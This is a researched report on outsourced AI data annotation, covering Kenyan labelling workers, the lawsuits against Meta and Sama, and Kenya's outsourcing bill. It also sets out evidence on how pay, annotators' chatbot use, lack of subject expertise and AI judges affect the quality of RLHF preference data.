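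Both sets of findings have limits. WageIndicator ran its survey with a workers' association during the 2026 layoffs, when people may have been especially worried, and its 57 volunteers cannot represent the whole workforce. After Sama refused to let Fairwork visit its offices or run a company-wide survey, Fairwork found 32 Sama workers to interview through unions, other contacts and a public call. It gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Fairwork awards points only where it has enough evidence, so a missing point does not prove a violation. During the assessment, Sama made or promised 22 changes, such as paying for compulsory meetings that could previously fall outside paid hours.

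### Unions and lawsuits

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked for Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first content moderators' union, according to BHRRC. Content moderators decide which posts a social network should remove, whereas annotators produce data for AI. The workers who read toxic text for OpenAI's filter were training an AI system, but they faced the same kind of material as moderators.

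Annotators later set up the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay and mental health support. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that it gained 339 members in its first week, and by June 2026 it had 1,100. The association says one early improvement is that CloudFactory, another outsourcing company, now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects. Sama has adopted a policy that recognises its workers' right to unionise, but by late 2025 it had not recognised any independent body to bargain for them.

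The main lawsuits are about content moderation for Facebook, not AI training. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, describes two labour cases against Meta and Sama. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, filed the first in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. In March 2023, after Sama closed its moderation business, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They also accused Meta of telling its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. (A separate case concerns Facebook's alleged role in spreading hate speech during the war in Ethiopia, and is not a labour dispute.)

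In both labour cases, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company. In the second, it also argued that it did not employ the moderators. In June 2023 a judge ruled in an interim order that Meta was their "true employer", partly because the moderators used its software to review posts. Mediation failed later that year, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go ahead.

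A further ruling in April 2026 allowed full hearings to proceed and required Meta and Sama to answer Motaung's amended claims, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). It did not decide whether either company was liable. The dispute was still unresolved in November, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group led by Mutemi, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

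A final ruling against Meta could also help annotators, but the argument about software would work best for those who use the AI company's own tools. Remotasks workers used Scale AI's website, so by the same reasoning their employer would be Scale AI, not the company that ordered the data.

Some of the people who labelled text for ChatGPT petitioned the government to investigate their working conditions. The EastAfrican's *More Kenyans take up dispute-riven tech jobs* found no public inquiry or policy review in response, and reported that the government was directing more Kenyans to similar work.

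### Kenya's outsourcing bill

The government sees outsourcing as a source of jobs for young people. The industry employed about 35,000 Kenyans in 2025 and could employ 100,000 within three or four years, according to an estimate by the consultancy Genesis cited in The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025).

Two months after the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued, the government proposed the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. It would make an outsourcing company responsible for its employees' claims and bar it from arguing that someone else had benefited from their work. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* says this could curb exploitation because vendors could no longer blame their clients. But *Kenya*, a study of technology companies' influence there by the Dutch research group SOMO, concludes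 that workers could then sue Sama but not Meta. If so, the bill would protect Meta, which has more money and more control over the work.

The politicians behind the bill presented it as help for the industry. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, said outsourcing companies had asked for the change. President Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that Sama had faced "real trouble" in court, and promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". But the bill would still leave Sama itself open to claims. Meta has denied lobbying for it.

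The bill was still before Parliament in late 2025, and 35 workers had gone to court to challenge it. Kenya could lose work under a law that made clients liable, because clients can move the work to another country. After the moderators sued, Meta's content moderation moved to Ghana, according to a media investigation that SOMO cites.

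## Whether outsourced piecework changes the data

Paying someone $1.44 an hour to read graphic material is open to ethical objection however good the labels are. Low pay and payment by the task may also make annotators' judgements worse, but that is an empirical question, and the answer isn't obvious because pay alone doesn't determine how carefully someone works.

### Does higher pay buy better work?

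In the best-known experiments, published in 2009, Mason and Watts varied the pay for small tasks on Mechanical Turk. Workers did more tasks when each one paid more, but they did not do them any better. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them further. The form of payment did affect quality, as a quota system got better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

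Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, list several studies in which higher pay left quality unchanged, but in their own experiment bonuses improved it. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article with 20 spelling mistakes inserted. Everyone had accepted the job for 50 cents. Some workers then learned that they would get another dollar whatever they did, and they found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Others would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. This group also found 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus, but at a lower cost than the guaranteed bonus, because not everyone earned the dollar.

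The researchers also told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their 50 cents. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without that guarantee. Ho and colleagues infer that people on Mechanical Turk work partly to avoid rejection, and try harder when they have more money to lose. Earlier studies may have missed this because their tasks were easy or their instructions had already given workers an idea of what would be accepted. This complicates criticism of piecework, because the threat of rejection that Remotasks workers resented can also make people more careful.

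A bonus also has to be large enough for workers to care about it. Ho and colleagues found that small bonuses improved quality little or not at all, and that the difference between two large ones can be hard to detect. This may be why *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that bonus size alone changed neither quality nor effort. The smallest bonus in that study was four times the basic payment, and it had no group without a bonus.

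Ho and colleagues then compared four kinds of task and found that bonuses helped only where people who spent longer did better work. Checking a summary against its source text is probably one of these tasks. Comparing two explanations of a drug interaction may not be, because a crowdworker who knows no pharmacology can read both carefully and still pick the more confident one. Higher pay can therefore make workers more attentive, but it won't make them more knowledgeable. The experiments could not show whether higher pay would attract people with the right knowledge, since they drew on workers already on the platform. They also lasted only minutes, so we can learn little from them about the effects of working for a Nairobi labeller's wage for a year.

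In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting others' answers. Paying annotators this way would be risky in RLHF, because someone who alone notices a false claim would lose money by rating the response lower for it.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Paying workers by the task rewards speed, and since ChatGPT's release the easiest way to do many writing tasks has been to give them to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated how many crowdworkers were doing this. In June 2023 they had 44 workers on Mechanical Turk condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words, for $1 each.

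Ready-made detectors were not good enough. One of them, GPTZero, caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. So they trained a classifier of their own, using summaries that people had written for a study in 2019 and others that ChatGPT had written from the same instructions. On summaries kept back for testing, it was right 99% of the time. It then marked 21 of the 46 new summaries as more likely ChatGPT's work than a person's, and 15 when the researchers required a probability of 98%. This gave their estimate of 33% to 46%. (With so few summaries, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.)

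The researchers also recorded the workers' keystrokes, which the classifier did not see. The classifier labelled all five summaries typed without any pasting as human. It attributed ten of the 13 summaries that involved pasting but shared little text with the original abstract to ChatGPT. This makes the estimate more credible, but only for this task, which the researchers chose because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots.

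Some of the same researchers repeated the task a month later on Prolific, a platform designed for academic studies, and reported the results in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). In the newest measurement, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on both platforms. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted something into every written answer, or who admitted using a chatbot.

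| Date | Platform | Task | Suspected chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summaries | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summaries | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Survey | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Survey | 84% |

Who gets onto a platform seems to affect these rates more than hourly pay does. The workers on Mechanical Turk earned about $15 an hour in both years, far more than Sama's labellers. In 2025 people on Prolific earned the same and had to meet the same entry requirements, yet Xu and Malkin flagged only a tenth as many of them. They also found that 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of people running several accounts or working together.

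Measures against chatbot use have had mixed results. On Prolific in 2023, asking workers not to use a chatbot and showing them the text as an image that they could not copy cut estimated chatbot use from 28% to 16%. But workers who were asked not to use one left more essential information out of their own summaries. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were junk, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

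Detecting chatbot use is unreliable too. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed chatbot-written text, and 28 of the 44 mentioned unusually fast work as a sign. Yet the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than other people, about ten minutes compared with six, although that difference could be due to chance.

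These studies all concern written text, but much of the human work in RLHF consists of choosing between answers. The evidence about that work is anecdotal. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, where people rate and critique ChatGPT's answers. One said of contractors using chatbots that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Two of the three worked through Mercor, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit chatbot use and that it removes anyone it catches.

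According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must not tell annotators what made them suspicious, and must not use AI detectors because they are unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI text and very fast work. Such checks may work on a written critique, but an annotator who only chooses between two answers produces no prose to inspect.

### What a copied judgement teaches the model

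A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox of either choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The Bradley–Terry formula gives an idea of the damage. Suppose 80 of 100 attentive annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and then 40 of the 100 stop judging honestly:

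| What the 40 annotators do | Votes for A | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly like the rest | 80 | 1.39 |
| Choose at random | 68 | 0.75 |
| Choose the answer they think is worse | 56 | 0.24 |
| Ask a chatbot that always picks B | 48 | −0.08 |

In this example, people who copy a chatbot do more harm than saboteurs because the copiers all make the same choice. The developer believes it has 100 people's opinions, but it has 60, plus one chatbot's opinion counted 40 times. This bias is systematic, so hiring more annotators from the same pool would not help.

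Text copied from chatbots is more alike than text that people write themselves, though not perfectly uniform, because chatbots vary their answers and annotators use different ones. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the summaries they attributed to chatbots a similarity score of 46%, compared with 27% for the others. Xu and Malkin found a similar pattern in their survey. The people they did not flag as using chatbots were also nearly three times as likely as those they flagged to ask for their drone data to be deleted, so a researcher who assumed that people wrote every answer would have underestimated how many people want this.

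The same loss can occur in supervised fine-tuning. If an annotator pastes in a chatbot's text as an example answer, the new model learns to imitate an older model instead of learning what the annotator knows about the subject.

Chatbot text can be better than human text by some measures. The suspected chatbot summaries on Prolific kept 40% of the original abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% in the human ones. Annotators who reach their own judgement and only use a chatbot to tidy the explanation are still supplying a human judgement. Developers also use AI judges openly, but then they know which model they are relying on, can test it for bias, and pay much less than they would for an annotator who secretly asks one.

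### Vetting, time and training

Weak vetting can harm the data even when the pay is attractive. In June 2025 the magazine *Inc.* reported on internal documents from Scale AI, the owner of Remotasks and Outlier, about a project called "Bulba Experts" that produced training data for Google. According to Landymore's summary in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the project with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models. The project was meant for experts, but a former manager said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required. The manager also recalled receiving 800 spammers in one batch.

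Many spammers still got paid, and a former contributor told *Inc.* that "people made so much money". Higher rates would have attracted more of them. Scale AI responded partly with internal guidelines that excluded people from whole countries, including Kenya, Egypt and Pakistan. This also shut out honest annotators, and some spammers the company had caught came back by disguising their location.

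Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything went to customers. Its reply is compatible with much of what the documents describe, because spam that contributors submitted could have been removed before the work reached Google. The former manager said there were too few people to catch all the spam, but Landymore gives no figure for how much got through.

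Around the same time, Business Insider found confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). This was mainly a security failure, but it adds to the impression that Scale AI had loose controls.

Honest annotators may also lack the time or preparation to do the work well. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Many employers set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers who had such estimates said they were often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained to do. Workers also complained that the standards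 for evaluating their work were unclear.

The survey relies on workers' own accounts and did not measure their accuracy. The union had an interest in the result, and the respondents included people who rate search results as well as those who work on chatbots. Still, the findings fit the proofreading experiment. If accuracy depends on how long people spend, a short time limit prevents the improvement a bonus would otherwise bring. Training also matters, because an annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will apply the wrong standard however hard they try, and a whole team with the same poor instructions may misunderstand them in the same way.

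The median pay in the survey was $15 an hour, the same rate at which many Mechanical Turk workers used chatbots. A company that doubled its rates but kept the same deadlines and lax vetting might see little improvement in its data. Fairness is a stronger reason to raise wages in Kenya than improving chatbots is.

### The "delve" hypothesis

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", much more than people do. In spring 2024, observers noticed that "delve" had suddenly become common in scientific papers. That April, the Guardian's technology newsletter connected chatbots' language with cheap, outsourced labour in Africa. The theory is that "delve" is more common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, that annotators there preferred answers containing it, and that RLHF then trained chatbots to use it with everyone.

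Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this theory in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their earlier study, summarised in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), found no evidence that word overuse came from a model's architecture, its method of picking words or its raw training data. That left human feedback as a possible cause, but they did not claim to have identified the source.

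In a new study, researchers compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one only pretrained and one also trained on human preferences. They gave both versions the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and counted how often words appeared in the continuations. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained model's text and 51 times per million in the text from the version trained on preferences. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125. Of 32 words that other researchers had identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common after the further training.

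This shows that the overuse appeared during post-training, but not which part of post-training caused it. The second model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, safety training and training to use software tools. Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to have this effect.

The researchers then tested whether people like the suspect words. They recruited 400 people on Prolific, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to imitate the workforce that AI companies often use. Each participant compared 20 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of these words and one with few. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, although the pay averaged $15 an hour. The rest chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

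RLHF can magnify such a small preference. A share of 52.4% means a gap of about 0.096 between the two scores. If training fully maximises the score minus the penalty for drifting, it multiplies the odds of the preferred version by

$$\exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{0.096}{0.1}\right) \approx 2.6$$

when $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that was equally likely to write either version would then write the one with more suspect words 72% of the time. So a taste too weak for any annotator to notice could plausibly change a chatbot's style.

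But the preference itself is uncertain. Juzek and Ward's main significance test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although most participants gave about 20 each. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and its figures imply a range of about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. The tiny p-value they report for this analysis comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Participants also chose the version with more suspect words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most.

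Even a firm preference would not show that African English was responsible. The experiment had no comparison group in Britain or the United States, where readers might have made the same choices. It also did not test "delve", because the researchers removed the best-known chatbot words in case participants recognised and disliked them. Sama's Kenyan workers, the annotators most closely associated with ChatGPT, did not compare answers.

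Juzek and Ward note that no one has yet substantiated the dialect explanation, and they offer two others. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the models may be speeding up a generational change in vocabulary. Alternatively, annotators who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, hurried reading would cause the bias, and annotators in Ohio working to the same deadlines would produce it too.

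## Annotators without the subject knowledge

Better vetting and longer deadlines help annotators judge answers within their ability, but do little for an annotator who never studied the subject. In December 2024 Google changed a rule that had let the people who rate its chatbot, Gemini, skip answers on subjects they didn't know.

These raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Their old instructions were to skip any prompt for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new ones read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the field, so someone with no scientific background would have to rate an answer to a niche question about cardiology. TechCrunch first reported the change from internal documents,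 and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, raters could now skip a task only if the prompt or answer was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping was surely meant to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood, and pointed to a new benchmark for factual accuracy. That benchmark checks answers against a supplied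 text, so it does not replace review by a specialist such as a cardiologist.

Google's argument has some merit. A person who knows no cardiology can still see that an answer is badly organised or ignores half the question, and if all such people skip the prompt, perhaps nobody will report those faults. A separate mark for format does no harm. But if the rater has to give a single overall verdict, their judgement of the format will look like a judgement of the whole answer, unless the developer uses the rater's note to discount it. Google did not mention in its statement what it does with the notes.

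Mistaken ratings can still affect a chatbot when they are used only to measure it, because a company is more likely to release a new version that it has measured as better. Google's summary of its training data also shows that some people's judgements do train Gemini, whether or not GlobalLogic's raters are among them.

Workers' later accounts suggest that raters had to judge more than the parts they understood. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One said he got several questions a day that he was not qualified to handle. Shortly before the interview, he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, of which he had "no knowledge". Another, a writer by profession, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for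 bladder cancer. A third had her time limit cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words.

The man with the astrophysics question was a "super rater", a grade that started at $21 an hour, compared with $16 for generalists. Some super raters had doctorates in physics, so GlobalLogic employed people who could have judged the answer, which was the contractor's point about skipping.

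### Random errors and shared ones

An annotator's ignorance does not always mislead the reward model. Suppose a share $p$ of well-informed people would prefer answer A to answer B, and each annotator makes the opposite choice by mistake with probability $e$. Votes for A then come from people who should choose A and don't err, and from people who should choose B and do:

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e$$

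If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.3, A gets 66% of the votes instead of 90%. An error rate of 0.3 results when 60% of the annotators know nothing and toss a coin, while the rest make no mistakes. The gap between the two scores in the reward model shrinks from about 2.2 points to 0.7. A stays ahead for any $e$ below one half, and the preference disappears only when everyone tosses a coin.

A developer can make up for random errors by buying more judgements. In this example a single annotator chooses A 66% of the time, a majority of three does so 73% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so 95% of the time.

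People who don't know a subject usually judge by what they can see, such as length, layout or a confident tone, rather than choosing at random. If A is correct but cautious and B is wrong but confident, most of their errors will favour B. The last column below assumes that 30% of the people who should prefer A choose B because it sounds more confident, and that nobody makes the opposite error.

| Well-informed people who prefer A | Votes for A with 30% random errors | Votes for A when 30% of its supporters switch to B |
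|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 63% |
| 70% | 58% | 49% |
| 60% | 54% | 42% |

When nearly all well-informed people prefer A, random errors and a shared liking for confidence do similar damage. When the preference is weaker, A still gets most of the votes if the errors are random, but B gets most of them if annotators share a liking for confidence. Adding annotators then makes the majority more likely to choose B. If 42% of votes go to A, a single annotator picks B 58% of the time, the majority of a group of 25 picks it 79% of the time, and the majority of a group of 1,001 picks it almost every time.

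When annotators don't know the subject and guess at random, their choices give the reward model no pattern to learn. But a preference for confident wording is easy for the model to learn, because it affects their choices between answers about cardiology, tax and plumbing alike.

### How tone affects fact-checking

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured the effect of tone using five models of that time. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

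| Hidden instruction on tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the authoritative answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the reverse. (These figures leave out refusals. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they also made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

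The crowdworkers were paying attention. As a test, Hosking and colleagues had included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and in an earlier round of the study the crowdworkers marked these down more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in them, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. The researchers suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences their judgement of each fault. This is a problem for any scheme that has annotators rate only some aspects of an answer, because they may not be able to judge those aspects separately.

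Factual errors also had little influence on marks for overall quality. A separate group of crowdworkers marked the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A refusal to answer lowered the mark far more than a factual error did. In the experiment on tone, answers that sounded more assertive got higher marks, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

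The researchers were not experts in the answers' subjects, and they knew what they were testing for. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, so their errors came partly from failing to check. An annotator who cannot follow the subject at all has even less to judge by besides tone. The percentages are out of date, because today's models make different mistakes and far fewer of them on tasks like these.

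### Meta's experiment with three annotators

More recent evidence shows how well a reward model copes with disagreement when no fact is at stake. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For one experiment they had three annotators independently choose the more engaging of two replies. They then made three training sets from the same judgements:

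- only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed;
- every judgement, including those that contradicted each other;
- one judgement per pair, picked at random from the three.

The researchers trained reward models on each set and tested them on other pairs with unanimous verdicts. A reward model without this training predicted 66.8% of those verdicts correctly. Training on unanimous pairs raised this to 70.9%, training on all the judgements to 70.6%, and training on one random judgement per pair to 71.0%. A second type of reward model, which reads both replies together, gave similar results. Collecting one judgement per pair costs a third as much as collecting three, so for this purpose the extra judgements were not worth paying for.

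The formula for random errors predicts this result. The unanimous set was cleaner but smaller, and the reward model could average out the noise in the others.

Noise was a bigger problem when Nie and colleagues used single judgements as the test. The same reward model's accuracy was then 59% without training and between 59% and 60% after it, so an improvement that was clear on the unanimous pairs barely showed. This bears on Google's defence of its rule, since Google says it uses its raters for measurement. Google averages over many ratings, which helps with noise but not with a preference that the raters share.

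Nie and colleagues warn that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter standards of agreement. Even strict agreement would not be enough if the annotators lacked subject knowledge, because three laypeople could all believe the same confidently stated falsehood. The test pairs in Meta's experiment came from the same annotators as the training pairs, so a bias shared by all three would have been counted as the right answer.

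### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

The obvious remedy is to hire people who know the subject, as AI companies increasingly do. Measuring how much difference this makes requires experts and crowdworkers to judge the same answers, with each group's judgments recorded separately. Few public datasets allow this. The best known is MultiPref (2024), which contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the same data, reports that there were 227 annotators in total and that the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field.

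In *Whose Gold?*, an August 2026 reanalysis, Jha turned the verdicts into three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so there was no majority preference among the experts for those comparisons.

A researcher can invent a rule for such splits, but the rule then produces much of the result. Suppose both crowdworkers choose B, while one expert chooses B and the other A. A rule that settles every split in favour of A makes A the experts' choice, so the two groups have named opposite winners, even though three of the four people chose B. A rule that turns every split into a tie gives a milder difference. Jha tried several:

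| Treatment of splits within a group | Groups give different labels | Groups name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only comparisons without splits | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

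The verdicts in this dataset favour B over A by 1.78 to 1, so the rules that put A first do the most damage by overriding the more common choice.

Jha's main analysis avoids the problem by using only the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels in 23.6% of these. They named opposite winners in about 265 comparisons (9.2%), and in about 415 one group saw a tie and the other picked a winner. The 2.5% in the second row of the table is the same 265 or so opposite verdicts as a share of all 10,461 comparisons, because when a split counts as a tie, a group can only name a winner if its two members agree.

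Experts and crowdworkers reverse each other on 9.2% of answers, or about one in eleven, but this figure applies to only about a quarter of the data. Jha calls it a floor, because people probably agree more readily on easy items. That may be right, but the data cannot confirm it, since nobody knows which way the split pairs would have gone with more annotators.

Some of these contradictions would occur even if experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes. If 80% of each group prefers A, a pair of annotators from either group will agree on A 64% of the time and on B 4% of the time. When both pairs are unanimous, they will contradict each other about 11% of the time by chance alone. Separating chance from expertise would require a second pair of experts on each comparison, and MultiPref has only one.

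Jha's other dataset comes closest to such a check. It contains judgements on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, by its creators and by experts they recruited. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers, yet they contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did. The comparison is loose because the questions and models were different, but it suggests that part of the difference in MultiPref comes from asking different people, whatever they know.

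The figures also don't show which group was right, because Jha compares the two groups' labels with each other and not with a key of correct answers. Even knowledgeable people miss errors that take a long time to find. The reanalysis is good evidence that a developer's choice of annotators changes many individual labels, but much weaker evidence that hiring experts makes those labels more accurate.

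### Why rankings hide the differences

The experts' and crowdworkers' verdicts produced the same ranking of the six models on the comparisons without splits, and under most of the rules for handling splits. This match alone doesn't show that a company's choice of annotators is unimportant.

A ranking depends on each model's win rate, and each model in MultiPref appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average. If a change of annotators turns 100 of a model's wins into losses and 100 of its losses into wins, 200 labels change but its win rate stays the same. In Jha's data, switching from experts to crowdworkers moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two models can trade places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the original gap between their win rates.

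The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. By Jha's estimate, the two closest models had a 38% chance of swapping and happened not to, and the chance of at least one change somewhere in the ranking was 28%. With more models in the same range, the gaps get smaller. The estimated chance of a change is 86% for ten models and over 99.9% for 20. (This assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that the change of annotators affects each one independently, which six models are too few to test properly.)

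A reward model learns from the individual labels, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that it will learn the same thing from both groups. Jha expects the differences between the groups' labels to affect reward models, but did not train one. Meta's experiment gives some reason to doubt this where the differences are random, because a reward model can average them out much as a ranking does.

Differences between experts' and crowdworkers' choices are dangerous when they have a consistent cause. If experts reject an answer because it recommends an unsafe dose, and crowdworkers can't see the mistake, a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels won't learn to penalise such mistakes. This would not show up in the ranking if all six models made that kind of mistake about equally often. Jha did not examine why experts and crowdworkers chose differently, so the share of differences with a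 consistent cause is unknown.

### AI judges and the crowd's taste

A developer that lacks experts may use an AI judge instead, but the judge's preferences may be closer to those of crowdworkers than to those of experts. Jha tested three open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on 2,500 of the MultiPref comparisons each. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

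These figures cover only the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. Across all comparisons the lean was smaller but still noticeable, between 2.2 and 4.3 points, though for two of the judges the margin of error reached zero.

It is also smaller than the effect of some details that developers seldom report. Swapping the order of the answers reversed one judge's preference on 44.6% of comparisons and the others' on about 24%. When only the required format of the verdict changed, a judge gave the same verdict just 47.2% of the time.

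Jha does not know why the judges lean towards the crowd. Noisier expert labels do not seem to explain it, because the steadiest judge should then have leaned the most, and it leaned the least. Developers may have trained these judges on crowdworkers' preferences, though Jha has not tested this. If they did, a company that replaced its crowdworkers with an AI judge would keep some of the crowd's preferences. Whatever the cause, the reported rate at which an AI judge "agrees with humans" can change by several percentage points depending on which humans the developer hired.

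### What expertise cannot settle

Experts disagree even on narrow questions. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, an October 2026 product evaluation, experts judged whether an answer stated a particular claim. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a more detailed label with three options, it was 0.49. The researchers had decided beforehand to require 0.80 and 0.667 to call an AI judge adequate. The experts' labels still gave the same overall winner as the AI judge's, so a panel can be useful for comparing two systems even if it is unreliable on single answers.

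One AI judge in that evaluation agreed with individual experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. The paper sensibly does not call the judge superior, since the experts were divided and a judge could agree with many of them and still be wrong.

Some disagreement arises because the experts' knowledge doesn't quite match the question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI-written research reports, asked its experts to reconsider the questions on which their scores differed most from an AI model's. They could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. They deferred to the model more often when the question was near their field than when it was squarely within it. This may be reasonable, because they had more to learn from the model's explanation. But a developer who asks a physicist with a doctorate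 about a neighbouring branch of physics, and shows the physicist an AI model's opinion first, may largely get the model's opinion back.

Vague instructions are another cause, and one that developers can address. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in the field, classified the texts themselves and had 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers do the same, using the same written rules. The texts that divided the researchers also tended to divide the models and the crowdworkers. When the team clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among the people and between people and models. Those tasks had fixed categories, however, and it is harder to write a rule for judging which of two explanations is better.

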